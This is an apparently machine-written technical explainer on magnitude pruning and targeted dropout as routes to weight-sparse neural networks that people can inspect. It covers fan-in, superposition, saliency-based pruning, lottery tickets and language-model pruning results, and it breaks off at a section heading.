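# Magnitude pruning and targeted dropout as a route to sparse neural networks that people can inspect

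## Weights, sparsity and what it means to inspect a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training sets automatically. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Targeted dropout trains a network so that it still works after this deletion. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced targeted dropout in *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout* to make networks smaller.

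Some researchers think small networks of this kind could also be easier to inspect. If a network is trained so that most of its weights can be removed, leaving a few per neuron, a person may be able to understand what remains. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests that a neuron in a readable network might connect to a few dozen others, compared with thousands in an ordinary network. The OpenAI researchers forced most weights to zero during training rather than using targeted dropout, so their results are evidence about sparse networks in general.

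### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron, or unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals alone. With inputs $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, the output is

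$$y = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0, with weights 1.5, −0.6 and 0.02 and a bias of −0.2. The total is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.02 − 0.2 = 0.72, and since this is positive, the output is also 0.72. If the inputs change to 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0, the total is −0.57 and the output is 0. Setting the third weight to zero only lowers the first output from 0.72 to 0.70 and leaves the second at 0, which is the intuition behind deleting small weights.

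A layer is a group of neurons that all read from the same inputs. One example is a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. Its inputs are the 784 pixel brightnesses, which feed a layer of 32 neurons, then a second layer of 32, then 10 output neurons, one per digit. The two middle layers are called "hidden" because their values are neither inputs nor answers. The output neurons usually have no ReLU, and the digit with the highest output is the network's answer. Every neuron has one weight for each value in the layer below, so there are 784 × 32 = 25,088 weights in the first hidden layer, 32 × 32 = 1,024 in the second and 32 × 10 = 320 in the output layer. The total is 26,432 weights, plus 74 biases. Researchers who tried to interpret a pruned digit classifier in 2020 used a network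 of this shape.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a classifier, a formula first converts the ten outputs into probabilities that sum to 1, and the loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Training starts from small random weights. At each step of gradient descent, the training program takes a batch of images, computes how steeply the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would rise if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

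$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps, the loss on the training images is low. The network may still do worse on new images, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore report test accuracy, the share of held-out images that the network classifies correctly. For language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), they often report the loss itself.

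### Sparsity and fan-in

Sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero. A dense network has almost no zero weights. At 99% sparsity, the digit network would keep about 264 of its 26,432 weights.

Fan-in, the number of nonzero weights that enter a neuron, is a more useful measure for a person who wants to read the network. A layer's average fan-in is the number of values in the layer below times the share of weights that remain after pruning. If pruning removes the same share of weights from every layer of the digit network, the averages are as follows.

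| Layer | Weights when dense | Fan-in when dense | Mean fan-in at 90% sparsity | Mean fan-in at 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden (32 neurons) | 25,088 | 784 | 78.4 | 7.8 |
| Second hidden (32 neurons) | 1,024 | 32 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Output (10 neurons) | 320 | 32 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The network in the last column would not work. Its second hidden layer would keep only ten weights, so at least 22 of the layer's 32 neurons would have no input, and at least seven of the ten digits would each get a score that never changed from image to image. A small network can reach 99% sparsity only if most of the deletions fall in its first layer, which holds 95% of the weights. In a wider network, a neuron with 30,000 possible inputs still has 30 of them at 99.9% sparsity. The same sparsity can therefore affect networks of different sizes very differently.

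Averages also hide large differences within a layer. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020) points out that all neurons in a dense layer have the same fan-in, while in a sparse layer it can differ for every neuron. *Dynamic Sparse Training with Structured Sparsity* (2023) examined networks trained with RigL, a method that relocates connections during training, and found neurons with up to ten times their layer's mean number of connections. It proposes a method that gives every neuron in a layer the same fan-in, apparently with little loss in performance. Researchers can also make fan-in uneven on purpose. *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks* (2026) tested layers on 784 inputs at 90% sparsity in which fan-in ranged from about 100 down to nearly 1. Someone inspecting such a layer would find some neurons trivial and others about as hard to understand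 as those in a dense layer.

### Sparse weights, sparse activations and mixture-of-experts models

The word "sparse" also commonly describes activations. A neuron's activation is its output on a particular input, and a network has sparse activations if most of its neurons output zero, or close to it, on any one input. Weights are fixed once training ends, whereas the set of active neurons changes from one input to the next. A network can have either kind of sparsity without the other. The sparsest language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) have about one nonzero weight in 1,000, but one nonzero activation in four.

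Almost all the weights in a mixture-of-experts language model are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class such models as weight-dense. People often call them sparse because each token uses only part of the network. Each layer contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Pruning and targeted dropout, when applied to single weights, are instead meant to make the weights themselves sparse.

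Models with dense weights can tolerate sparse activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in each token's chosen experts to zero raised the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts the neurons that each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Tracing a single token through that model would mean following all of those neurons, each with a full set of incoming weights.

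### Ordinary dropout

Targeted dropout modifies dropout, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed as a remedy for overfitting in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. Each time the network processes a training image, every hidden neuron has a 50% chance of being absent. A neuron therefore can't depend on particular other neurons to correct its mistakes, and has to be useful in many different combinations. On MNIST, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors on the 10,000 test images. Dropout, together with a cap on the size of each neuron's incoming weights, cut this to about 130, and randomly removing 20% of the pixels as well cut it to about 110.

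A random mask of zeros and ones does the removing. Let $X$ be the values entering a layer, $W$ its matrix of weights and $\alpha$ the drop rate. Each entry of the mask $M$ is 0 with probability $\alpha$ and 1 otherwise, and the training program draws a fresh mask for each pass. In the notation of Gomez and colleagues, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, the total before the bias is

$$Y = (X \odot M)\,W \qquad \text{(unit dropout)}$$

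$$Y = X\,(W \odot M) \qquad \text{(weight dropout)}$$

Unit dropout switches off a whole neuron. When a neuron in the first hidden layer of the digit network drops out, all 32 neurons above it lose that input. *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013) introduced weight dropout, which cuts single connections, so one neuron above may lose the input while its neighbour keeps it. In the three-input example, a mask that removes the middle connection takes away the −0.3 and raises the output from 0.72 to 1.02 for that pass. Gradient descent then adjusts the remaining weights as if the missing one did not exist.

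Dropout removes neurons only during training, and afterwards every neuron and weight is back in place. Because more neurons are present than during training, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, multiply each neuron's outgoing weights by the probability that it was present, which keeps the expected totals the same. The finished network is as dense as one trained without dropout. Targeted dropout also uses a mask, but applies it mainly to the smallest weights or neurons, which pruning will later delete permanently.

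Early studies found that ordinary dropout affected legibility. A first-layer neuron's 784 weights form a picture when arranged in a 28-by-28 grid. In a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, Hinton and colleagues found that these pictures looked like pen strokes after training with dropout but were hard to interpret after ordinary training. Srivastava and colleagues found the same contrast in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Dropout also made the autoencoders' activations sparser, and the average activation fell from about 2.0 to 0.7. In restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network, however, ordinary training produced sharp strokes and dropout produced coarser shapes. The evidence on legibility comes only from looking at pictures, and none of these networks had sparse weights. These results give reason to think that random removal during training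 can change what neurons detect, but they are only weak evidence that it makes neurons easier to read.

### What "inspect" can mean

One way to inspect a network is to draw its whole computation, with a point for each value and an arrow for each nonzero weight. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) calls transparency at the level of the entire model "simulatability" and distinguishes it from "decomposability", the transparency of individual components. Weight sparsity simplifies the drawing because each deleted weight removes an arrow. The dense digit network needs 26,432 arrows, and the 99% sparse version needs about 264. But a complete drawing is practical only for very small networks, because nobody could take in a single diagram of a language model with millions of nonzero weights, however sparse the model is.

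Naming what one neuron responds to is a more modest goal, and it is possible in dense networks too. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, then gave them to another model, which could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, what activates a neuron can differ from what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs have no obvious connection, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the software is John the Ripper). *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights rather than neurons, and succeeds for far more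 of them in weight-sparse language models than in dense ones.

The third approach looks for the circuit behind one behaviour, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A circuit is a small set of parts and connections that is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers find it by ablation, which means removing parts of the model, or freezing them at their average value, and checking whether the behaviour survives. OpenAI requires that the circuit still work when the rest of the model is ablated, and that the model fail at the task when the circuit is ablated. A circuit can pass both tests while nearly all of the model remains unexplained, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of its sparse models are still uninterpreted. Compact circuits can also be found in models with dense weights. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,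 Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in ordinary dense language models and found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations in more readable units.

A claim that sparsity makes networks "interpretable" should specify whether the evidence concerns circuits or a complete drawing of the network, because a method can help people inspect circuits without helping them draw the whole network.

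### Superposition

Dense networks are usually said to be hard to read because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. A single neuron then takes part in many unrelated concepts, so no short name fits it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to store five input features in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and discarded the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so each feature interferes slightly with its neighbours, but if features rarely occur together, the errors are small and a ReLU can filter some of them out. (Sparsity here means how rarely a feature occurs,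 not how many weights are zero.) Elhage and colleagues conjectured that real networks are noisy imitations of much larger, sparser ones. This conjecture motivates the sparse-weight proposal, since one could try to train the larger, sparser network directly. Limiting each neuron to a few connections makes it difficult to spread a concept widely.

In October 2026, Cammarata disputed that explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong account of the best-known case, the image classifier InceptionV1. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, though the figure depends on what counts as a single job.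 Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. If these results hold up, sparse weights are much less necessary for identifying what neurons do than they seemed in 2022. They would still matter for tracing how neurons connect, because a neuron with a clear job can have thousands of incoming weights.

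## Magnitude pruning: removing the smallest weights

A good pruning method removes the weights whose loss harms the network least. Testing this directly, by setting each weight to zero in turn and measuring the network's loss, would take 26,432 measurements for the digit network and still wouldn't show the effect of removing many weights at once. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) instead estimates the damage from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Magnitude pruning uses a cruder estimate, the size of each weight, and the older method helps explain when that works.

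### Estimating the damage of a deletion

Suppose each weight $w_i$ moves by a small amount $\delta w_i$. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives the change in the loss:

$$\delta\mathcal{L} = \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \frac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \frac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j + O(\lVert\delta w\rVert^3)$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss along weight $i$, which gradient descent also uses. The curvature $h_{ii}$ is how fast that slope changes as weight $i$ changes, and $h_{ij}$ is how fast it changes as a different weight $j$ changes. The final term covers the terms of third order and above.

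Le Cun and colleagues keep only the sum that contains $h_{ii}$. The slopes are close to zero once training has converged, because the loss is then near a minimum. The pairwise terms drop out on the assumption that deleting several weights does as much damage as the separate deletions added together, and the final term drops out on the assumption that the loss is roughly quadratic. Deleting weight $k$ moves it by $-w_k$, so the estimated damage, which they call the weight's saliency, is

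$$s_k = \frac12\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2$$

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of 0.125. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, so deleting the smaller weight would do twice the damage. Magnitude pruning in effect assumes that every weight has the same curvature, in which case ranking by size and ranking by saliency would give the same order.

Computing the curvatures $h_{ii}$ takes about as much work as computing an ordinary gradient. The full table of second derivatives has about 6.5 million entries for the 2,600-weight network that Le Cun and colleagues pruned, and about 700 million for the digit network. But leaving out the pairwise terms can make the estimated damage too low when several weights are deleted together. Suppose two weights of 0.5 both read an input of 1, and the neuron's output should be 1. With a squared-error loss, deleting either weight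 raises the loss by 0.25. Deleting both raises it by 1, twice the sum of the separate estimates.

Le Cun and colleagues tested saliency-based pruning on a network that classified handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the training loss much less than deleting them in order of size, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The predicted increase in loss was accurate for about the first 800 deletions (30% of the weights) and too low after that. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before after 1,500 deletions (60% of the weights).

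Hassibi and Stork argued in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993) that removing the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones, because small weights can be necessary for low error. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, accounts for how pairs of weights jointly affect the error and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each removal.

### Weight size as a cheap substitute

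Le Cun and colleagues had already described deleting small weights as a reasonable first strategy. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, applied it to networks with tens of millions of weights, noting that second derivatives need extra computation. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Train the dense network.
2. Rank its weights by absolute value.
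3. Set the smallest to zero, and use a mask to hold them there.
4. Fine-tune the remaining weights, starting from their trained values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network reaches the target sparsity or loses too much accuracy.

Han and colleagues set a cut-off for each layer rather than a target sparsity. The cut-off was a constant times the standard deviation of the layer's weights, and they chose lower cut-offs for the layers most sensitive to pruning. They also tried deleting weights at random, with probabilities that depended on their size, but this gave worse results.

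Fine-tuning a network after pruning makes it possible to remove more weights without losing accuracy. Han and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights. Without fine-tuning, it began to lose accuracy when about a third of its connections were left. With repeated pruning and fine-tuning, it kept its accuracy with 6.7 million weights, about one in nine. Retraining the pruned network took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

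Ordinary dropout can continue during fine-tuning, but a pruned network has less capacity to overfit, so Han and colleagues multiply the drop rate by the square root of the share of connections that remain. If a layer keeps a ninth of its connections, a drop rate of 50% falls to about 17%.

Their recipe also relies on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A corner pixel that is black in every MNIST image always has a value of zero, so the gradient for every weight connected to it is zero too. Decay shrinks those weights towards zero. Otherwise they would keep their random starting values, and some might be large enough to survive pruning. In the MNIST network that Han and colleagues pruned, the surviving first-layer connections clustered on the centre of the image, where the digits are. They also delete any neuron that has lost all its incoming or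 all its outgoing connections, along with any connections it has left, because it no longer contributes anything useful. This leaves fewer parts for a person to inspect.

### One cut, repeated cuts and gradual schedules

One-shot pruning removes weights once and then fine-tunes the network. Iterative pruning removes fewer weights at a time and fine-tunes after each round, so the remaining weights can grow to make up for the lost ones before the next round. Without losing accuracy, Han and colleagues shrank AlexNet fivefold with one-shot pruning and ninefold with iterative pruning.

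A common rule is to remove the same share of the remaining weights in each round. At 20% per round, the digit network would keep about 2,840 of its 26,432 weights after ten rounds and about 240 after 21. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) still uses this loop to simplify networks that are part of a larger optimisation problem.

Gradual pruning merges the cuts into training. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, raise the sparsity according to

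$$s(p) = s_f - (s_f - s_i)\,(1 - p)^3$$

where $s_i$ is the initial sparsity (usually zero), $s_f$ the final sparsity and $p$ the share of the pruning period that has passed, which runs from 0 when pruning starts to 1 at the last cut. With a target of 90%, sparsity reaches 52% a quarter of the way through, 79% at the halfway point and 89% at three quarters. The cube makes the early cuts large, when there are plenty of redundant weights, and the late cuts small. The interval between cuts made almost no difference anywhere between 100 and 1,000 steps. The learning rate mattered more. If it is too low, the network can't recover from the cuts, and if it is too high, the ranking happens before the weights have settled. On the way to 87.5% sparsity, one image classifier suffered a near-total collapse in accuracy and then recovered almost as quickly.

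Accounts differ on whether a deleted weight can return. Zhu and Gupta write that masked weights receive no updates. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), who used the TensorFlow version of the same method in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, write that masked weights can become active again. If so, the method can restore a weight that it wrongly removed early on, which the loop that Han and colleagues used cannot do.

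Gradual pruning needs only one training run. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reports that a version of it is competitive with several established methods, including on a small MNIST network. The comparison uses results from the other methods' original papers instead of new runs, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test.

### The lottery ticket procedure

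Han and colleagues found that a pruned network recovered better from its trained weights than from new random ones. This raised the question of whether a sparse network could learn from the start at all. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a dense network contains a small subnetwork that can, provided that it begins with the right values. They look for it like this:

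1. Create a network with random initial weights $\theta_0$, and save them.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the smallest trained weights, which gives a mask $m$ of zeros and ones.
4. Return every surviving weight to its value in $\theta_0$, so that the new starting point is $m \odot \theta_0$, and train again.

Frankle and Carbin call step 4 a reset, and others often call it rewinding. Steps 2 to 4 can repeat, and each round cuts some of the remaining weights. Only the set of surviving connections carries over from one round to the next.

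On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Frankle and Carbin found subnetworks with 10–20% of the weights or fewer that matched the original network's accuracy in no more training steps. An MNIST subnetwork reset to its original starting values began to fall behind the full network only at 2.9% of the weights, compared with 21% when the same connections were given new random values. The procedure also worked with ordinary dropout, and Frankle and Carbin speculated that forms of dropout that target individual weights might make these subnetworks easier to find.

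The result did not carry over directly to larger models. Frankle and Carbin needed a slowly rising learning rate to find such subnetworks in deeper image classifiers. Gale and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on a translation model or on ResNet-50, a large image classifier. In both, networks that were sparse from the start of training did worse than networks pruned during training, and the gap grew with sparsity. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts many later works as support for the hypothesis but still lists scalability as an open issue. Someone who only wants a finished sparse network to inspect doesn't need the hypothesis to be true, and can keep the trained weights as Han and colleagues did.

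### Where size misleads

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually near 100, and a weight of 1 on an input that is usually near 0.1. The first connection contributes about 10 to the neuron's total and the second about 0.1, yet magnitude pruning would delete the first.

Large language models contain such inputs: a few activations are about 100 times larger than typical ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply the size of each weight by the size of its input. Their method, Wanda, gives the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$ the score

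$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input $j$ over a sample of text. In the example, the small weight now scores 100 times higher than the large one.

Wanda is close to Optimal Brain Damage applied to one neuron at a time. If the loss is the squared error in the neuron's own total, each weight's curvature is proportional to the sum of its squared inputs, so its saliency is proportional to the square of its Wanda score. Sun and colleagues tested Wanda on LLaMA-7B, a language model, at 50% sparsity. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. Perplexity was 5.68 for the dense model and, without fine-tuning, 17.29 after magnitude pruning and 7.26 after Wanda. It was 7.22 after SparseGPT, a second-order method that needs more compute and also adjusts the surviving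 weights.

Weight size also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but moves the incoming weights up a ranking by size and the outgoing weights down. Saliency stays the same because the change in curvature exactly cancels the rescaling. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) describes magnitude as "the correct geometric measure evaluated in the wrong metric" and treats Wanda's input factor as a partial correction.

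### Ranking by network, layer or neuron

How many connections each neuron keeps depends on which weights are ranked together. Suppose neuron A has weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, neuron B has weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and four of the eight can stay. Ranking all eight together removes all of B's weights, so B outputs the same value whatever the input. If each neuron instead keeps its two largest weights, A has 0.9 and 0.8 and B has 0.3 and 0.2. Ranking each layer separately can still remove all of B's weights if A and B are in the same layer.

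Only the per-neuron rule guarantees every neuron a few inputs and no more than a few. In the digit network, keeping five weights for each of the 74 neurons would leave 370 weights, a sparsity of 98.6%. Equal cuts to every layer would disconnect more than half of the second hidden layer at that sparsity. (A neuron with five inputs can still be useless if no later neuron reads its output.)

Whether it is more accurate to rank weights within each layer or across the whole network depends on the network and the score. Frankle and Carbin ranked weights across all the convolutional layers in their deeper image classifiers. In one of these, the first layer had 1,728 weights and the last had 2.35 million, so removing the same fraction from every layer would have turned the small early layers into bottlenecks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that ranking by size within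 layers worked better on OPT-125M, a small language model, at 90% sparsity with continued training. Ranking across the whole network gave a worse perplexity, 54.8 compared with 47.6. Typical weight sizes differ between parts of that model, and the network-wide ranking removed nearly all the weights in two groups in its attention layers, which move information between tokens. With a second-order score, which is comparable across layers, the network-wide ranking was slightly better.

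Sun and colleagues tested narrower groups on LLaMA-7B. Magnitude pruning improved from 17.29 to 13.41 when weights were ranked only against others entering the same neuron, and to 8.86 when they were ranked only against others leaving the same input. Weights in the second kind of group share one input, so Wanda's extra factor cancels out and both methods delete the same weights. But that grouping controls how many neurons receive each input and lets fan-in vary. For Wanda, per-neuron grouping was the best of those tested. Sun and colleagues saw no such benefit in image classifiers, so the reason to use per-neuron grouping on a digit network would be its even fan-in rather than better accuracy.

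### How well magnitude pruning compares

By 2019, researchers had proposed many methods more elaborate than magnitude pruning for choosing which weights to remove. Gale and colleagues compared gradual magnitude pruning with two of them in more than 4,000 experiments. Variational dropout learns a drop rate for each weight and deletes the weights with the highest rates. L0 regularisation adds a penalty for every nonzero weight. On the translation model, both did better than magnitude pruning at low to moderate sparsity. Magnitude pruning did best at high sparsity, even though it removed the same fraction of weights from every layer and the other two could learn how much to remove from each. Magnitude pruning also trained 1.24 times as fast as L0 regularisation and 1.65 times as fast as variational dropout.

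On ResNet-50, L0 regularisation failed to produce a usable sparse model, and variational dropout matched or outperformed magnitude pruning. Gale and colleagues then left the first layer dense, pruned the last layer to only 80% sparsity and trained for longer. With these changes, magnitude pruning performed best at all but the highest sparsity levels, and at 80% sparsity it reduced accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points. It was a strong baseline because it worked across a wide range of settings and needed little compute, which left time for longer training. Its weakness at the highest sparsity levels matters here because a network with a few weights per neuron is usually that sparse.

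Magnitude pruning seemed less successful on language models. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), removing half the weights of OPT-125M by magnitude raised its perplexity from 27.6 to 200, compared with 39 for Wanda and 37 for SparseGPT. At 90% sparsity, all three methods gave perplexities above 4,000. None of these models had been retrained, and according to *Small LLMs* (2026), perplexity straight after pruning is a poor guide to the final result. One model in that paper had a perplexity above 36,000 after pruning but reached the level of its rivals after retraining, though it had lost whole channels rather than scattered weights.

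Repairing a network after pruning removes much of magnitude pruning's disadvantage. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) removed two of every four consecutive weights from a range of models, then adjusted one block of layers at a time to reproduce the dense model's activations. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the repair lowered magnitude pruning's perplexity from 5,975 to 10.2, compared with 9.6 for Wanda. At 32 billion parameters, magnitude pruning was slightly better than both Wanda and SparseGPT. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, it was still well behind, with a perplexity of 31 compared with 20.

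Jang and colleagues went to much higher sparsity and retrained the whole model. Their method, BEST, combines the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage with the cubic schedule of Zhu and Gupta. It avoids computing curvatures by estimating them from the squared gradients that the training program already tracks. The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B, which scores 5.47 when dense.

| Sparsity | Magnitude, retrained | SparseGPT, retrained | BEST |
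|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.72 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 13.18 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 20.52 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | 50.40 | 35.53 | 19.67 |

Magnitude pruning performs about as well as SparseGPT up to 90% sparsity on this model, but worse beyond that. On the two Qwen models in the study, it was already clearly worse at 90%. The pruning schedule accounts for a good part of BEST's lead. When weights were chosen by the same score but removed in a single step, perplexity at 90% was 14.11 instead of 11.60. The retrained magnitude models were also pruned in a single step, so gradual magnitude pruning could do better than the table shows. BEST's models still got worse at arithmetic and open-ended questions, and only narrowly beat small dense models with a similar number of weights.

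There is less reason to use a more complicated score for small networks, where retraining takes little compute. *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) introduces a score that performed about as well as magnitude pruning on MNIST and clearly better on CIFAR-10. It also reports that magnitude pruning did well on networks trained with weight decay. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, still describes magnitude pruning as widely used and often surprisingly effective. It adds that industry has adopted more elaborate methods less often, partly because they are harder to implement.

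## Targeted dropout: training a network to survive pruning

Ordinary training lowers a network's loss with all its weights in place, so it does not encourage the network to work without its small weights. Suppose a neuron has a hundred inputs, all equal to 1, and must produce a weighted sum of 1. It can do so with one weight of 1 and the rest at zero, or with a hundred weights of 0.01. The loss is the same either way, but deleting every weight below 0.1 leaves the sum unchanged in the first case and reduces it to zero in the second. Fine-tuning can repair such damage afterwards. Gomez and colleagues aimed to prevent it by training the network so that its loss stays low when only its largest weights remain.

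Gomez and colleagues started from the observation that ordinary dropout removes random parts of the network at every training step, which makes the network tolerate random removals. (*Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) tests this tolerance by continuing to drop neurons at random after training.) But pruning doesn't remove weights at random. They reasoned that if someone plans to delete the smallest weights, dropout should apply mainly to those.

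The idea is slightly older than the 2019 paper. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues presented *Targeted Dropout* (2018) on 7 December 2018 at a workshop on compact deep neural networks at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper's abstract already describes the core of the method, which is to select candidates for pruning at each weight update and apply dropout to them.

### The procedure

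Targeted dropout has two parameters. The targeting proportion $\gamma$ is the share of weights, counted from the smallest, that can be switched off. The drop rate $\alpha$ is the chance that each of these candidates is switched off in a given step.

```
for each training step:
    for each layer except the output layer, with weights W:
        M = a matrix of ones with the same shape as W
        for each neuron (one column of W):
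            rank the neuron's incoming weights by absolute value
            for each weight in the smallest share γ:
                with chance α, set its entry in M to 0
        compute the layer's output with W ⊙ M in place of W
    compute the loss and the gradients of the remaining weights
    update those weights

after training:
    for each neuron, set the smallest share γ of its weights to 0
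```

The formula for the layer is the one for ordinary weight dropout, $Y = X(W \odot M)$, and only the choice of mask differs. A share $1-\gamma$ of the weights is always present, and the other weights are each present with probability $1-\alpha$. The expected share present in any step is therefore

$$(1-\gamma) + \gamma(1-\alpha) = 1 - \gamma\alpha$$

If a neuron has eight incoming weights, with $\gamma = 0.75$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the six smallest weights are candidates for dropout. On average, three of them drop out and five weights remain. The table shows one possible step.

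| Weight | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value used | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

If all eight inputs equal 1, the neuron's total before the bias is 0.52 with every weight present, 0.10 in this step, and 0.20 after the final pruning. If the rest of the network depends on a total of 0.52, the changes from step to step reduce the network's accuracy throughout training. Gradient descent can lessen this effect by making the neuron rely more on the weights 0.9 and −0.7, which never drop out.

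Pruning leaves every neuron in a layer with the same number of inputs, because the ranking compares only weights that enter the same neuron. Gomez and colleagues leave the output layer unpruned, so in the digit network each of the ten output neurons would keep all 32 of its inputs.

The unit version of targeted dropout switches off whole neurons. It ranks the columns of a weight matrix by their $L^2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is about 1.23 for the eight weights above. The fraction $\gamma$ of columns with the smallest norms become candidates, and each drops out with probability $\alpha$. This version saves more computation because it leaves an ordinary dense network with fewer neurons, but it does less to make the network easy to inspect. If half the neurons in each hidden layer of the digit network were removed, each remaining neuron in the first layer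 would still have 784 inputs, and fan-in in the layers above would fall only from 32 to 16.

### Why the candidates drop out at random

If every candidate were switched off at every step ($\alpha = 1$), those weights would receive no gradient and couldn't grow. One could become active again only if a protected weight shrank below it. The ranking at the start of training, when all the weights are still random, would largely decide which connections survive.

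With $\alpha = 0.5$, each candidate is present in half the steps and can learn in those. Suppose the weight of 0.2 in the example proves useful and grows to 0.8. At the next ranking it is the second largest, so it is safe from dropout, and the −0.7 becomes a candidate. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, also points out that small weights can recover in this way. The scheme still favours weights that are already large, because small ones learn in fewer steps. Gomez and colleagues call their criterion "self-reinforcing".

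The drop rate also determines how closely the network during training resembles the final pruned network. In the eight-weight example, all six candidates are dropped together in one step out of 64. A neuron with 784 inputs and $\gamma = 0.9$ has about 706 candidates, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ they will practically never all be dropped at once. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.99 leaves about seven of them in an average step, so the network trains in nearly its final form, which prepares it well for pruning. But each candidate is then trained in only one step out of a hundred, so a high drop rate is a poor way to find out which weights are worth keeping.

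### The argument from redundant subnetworks

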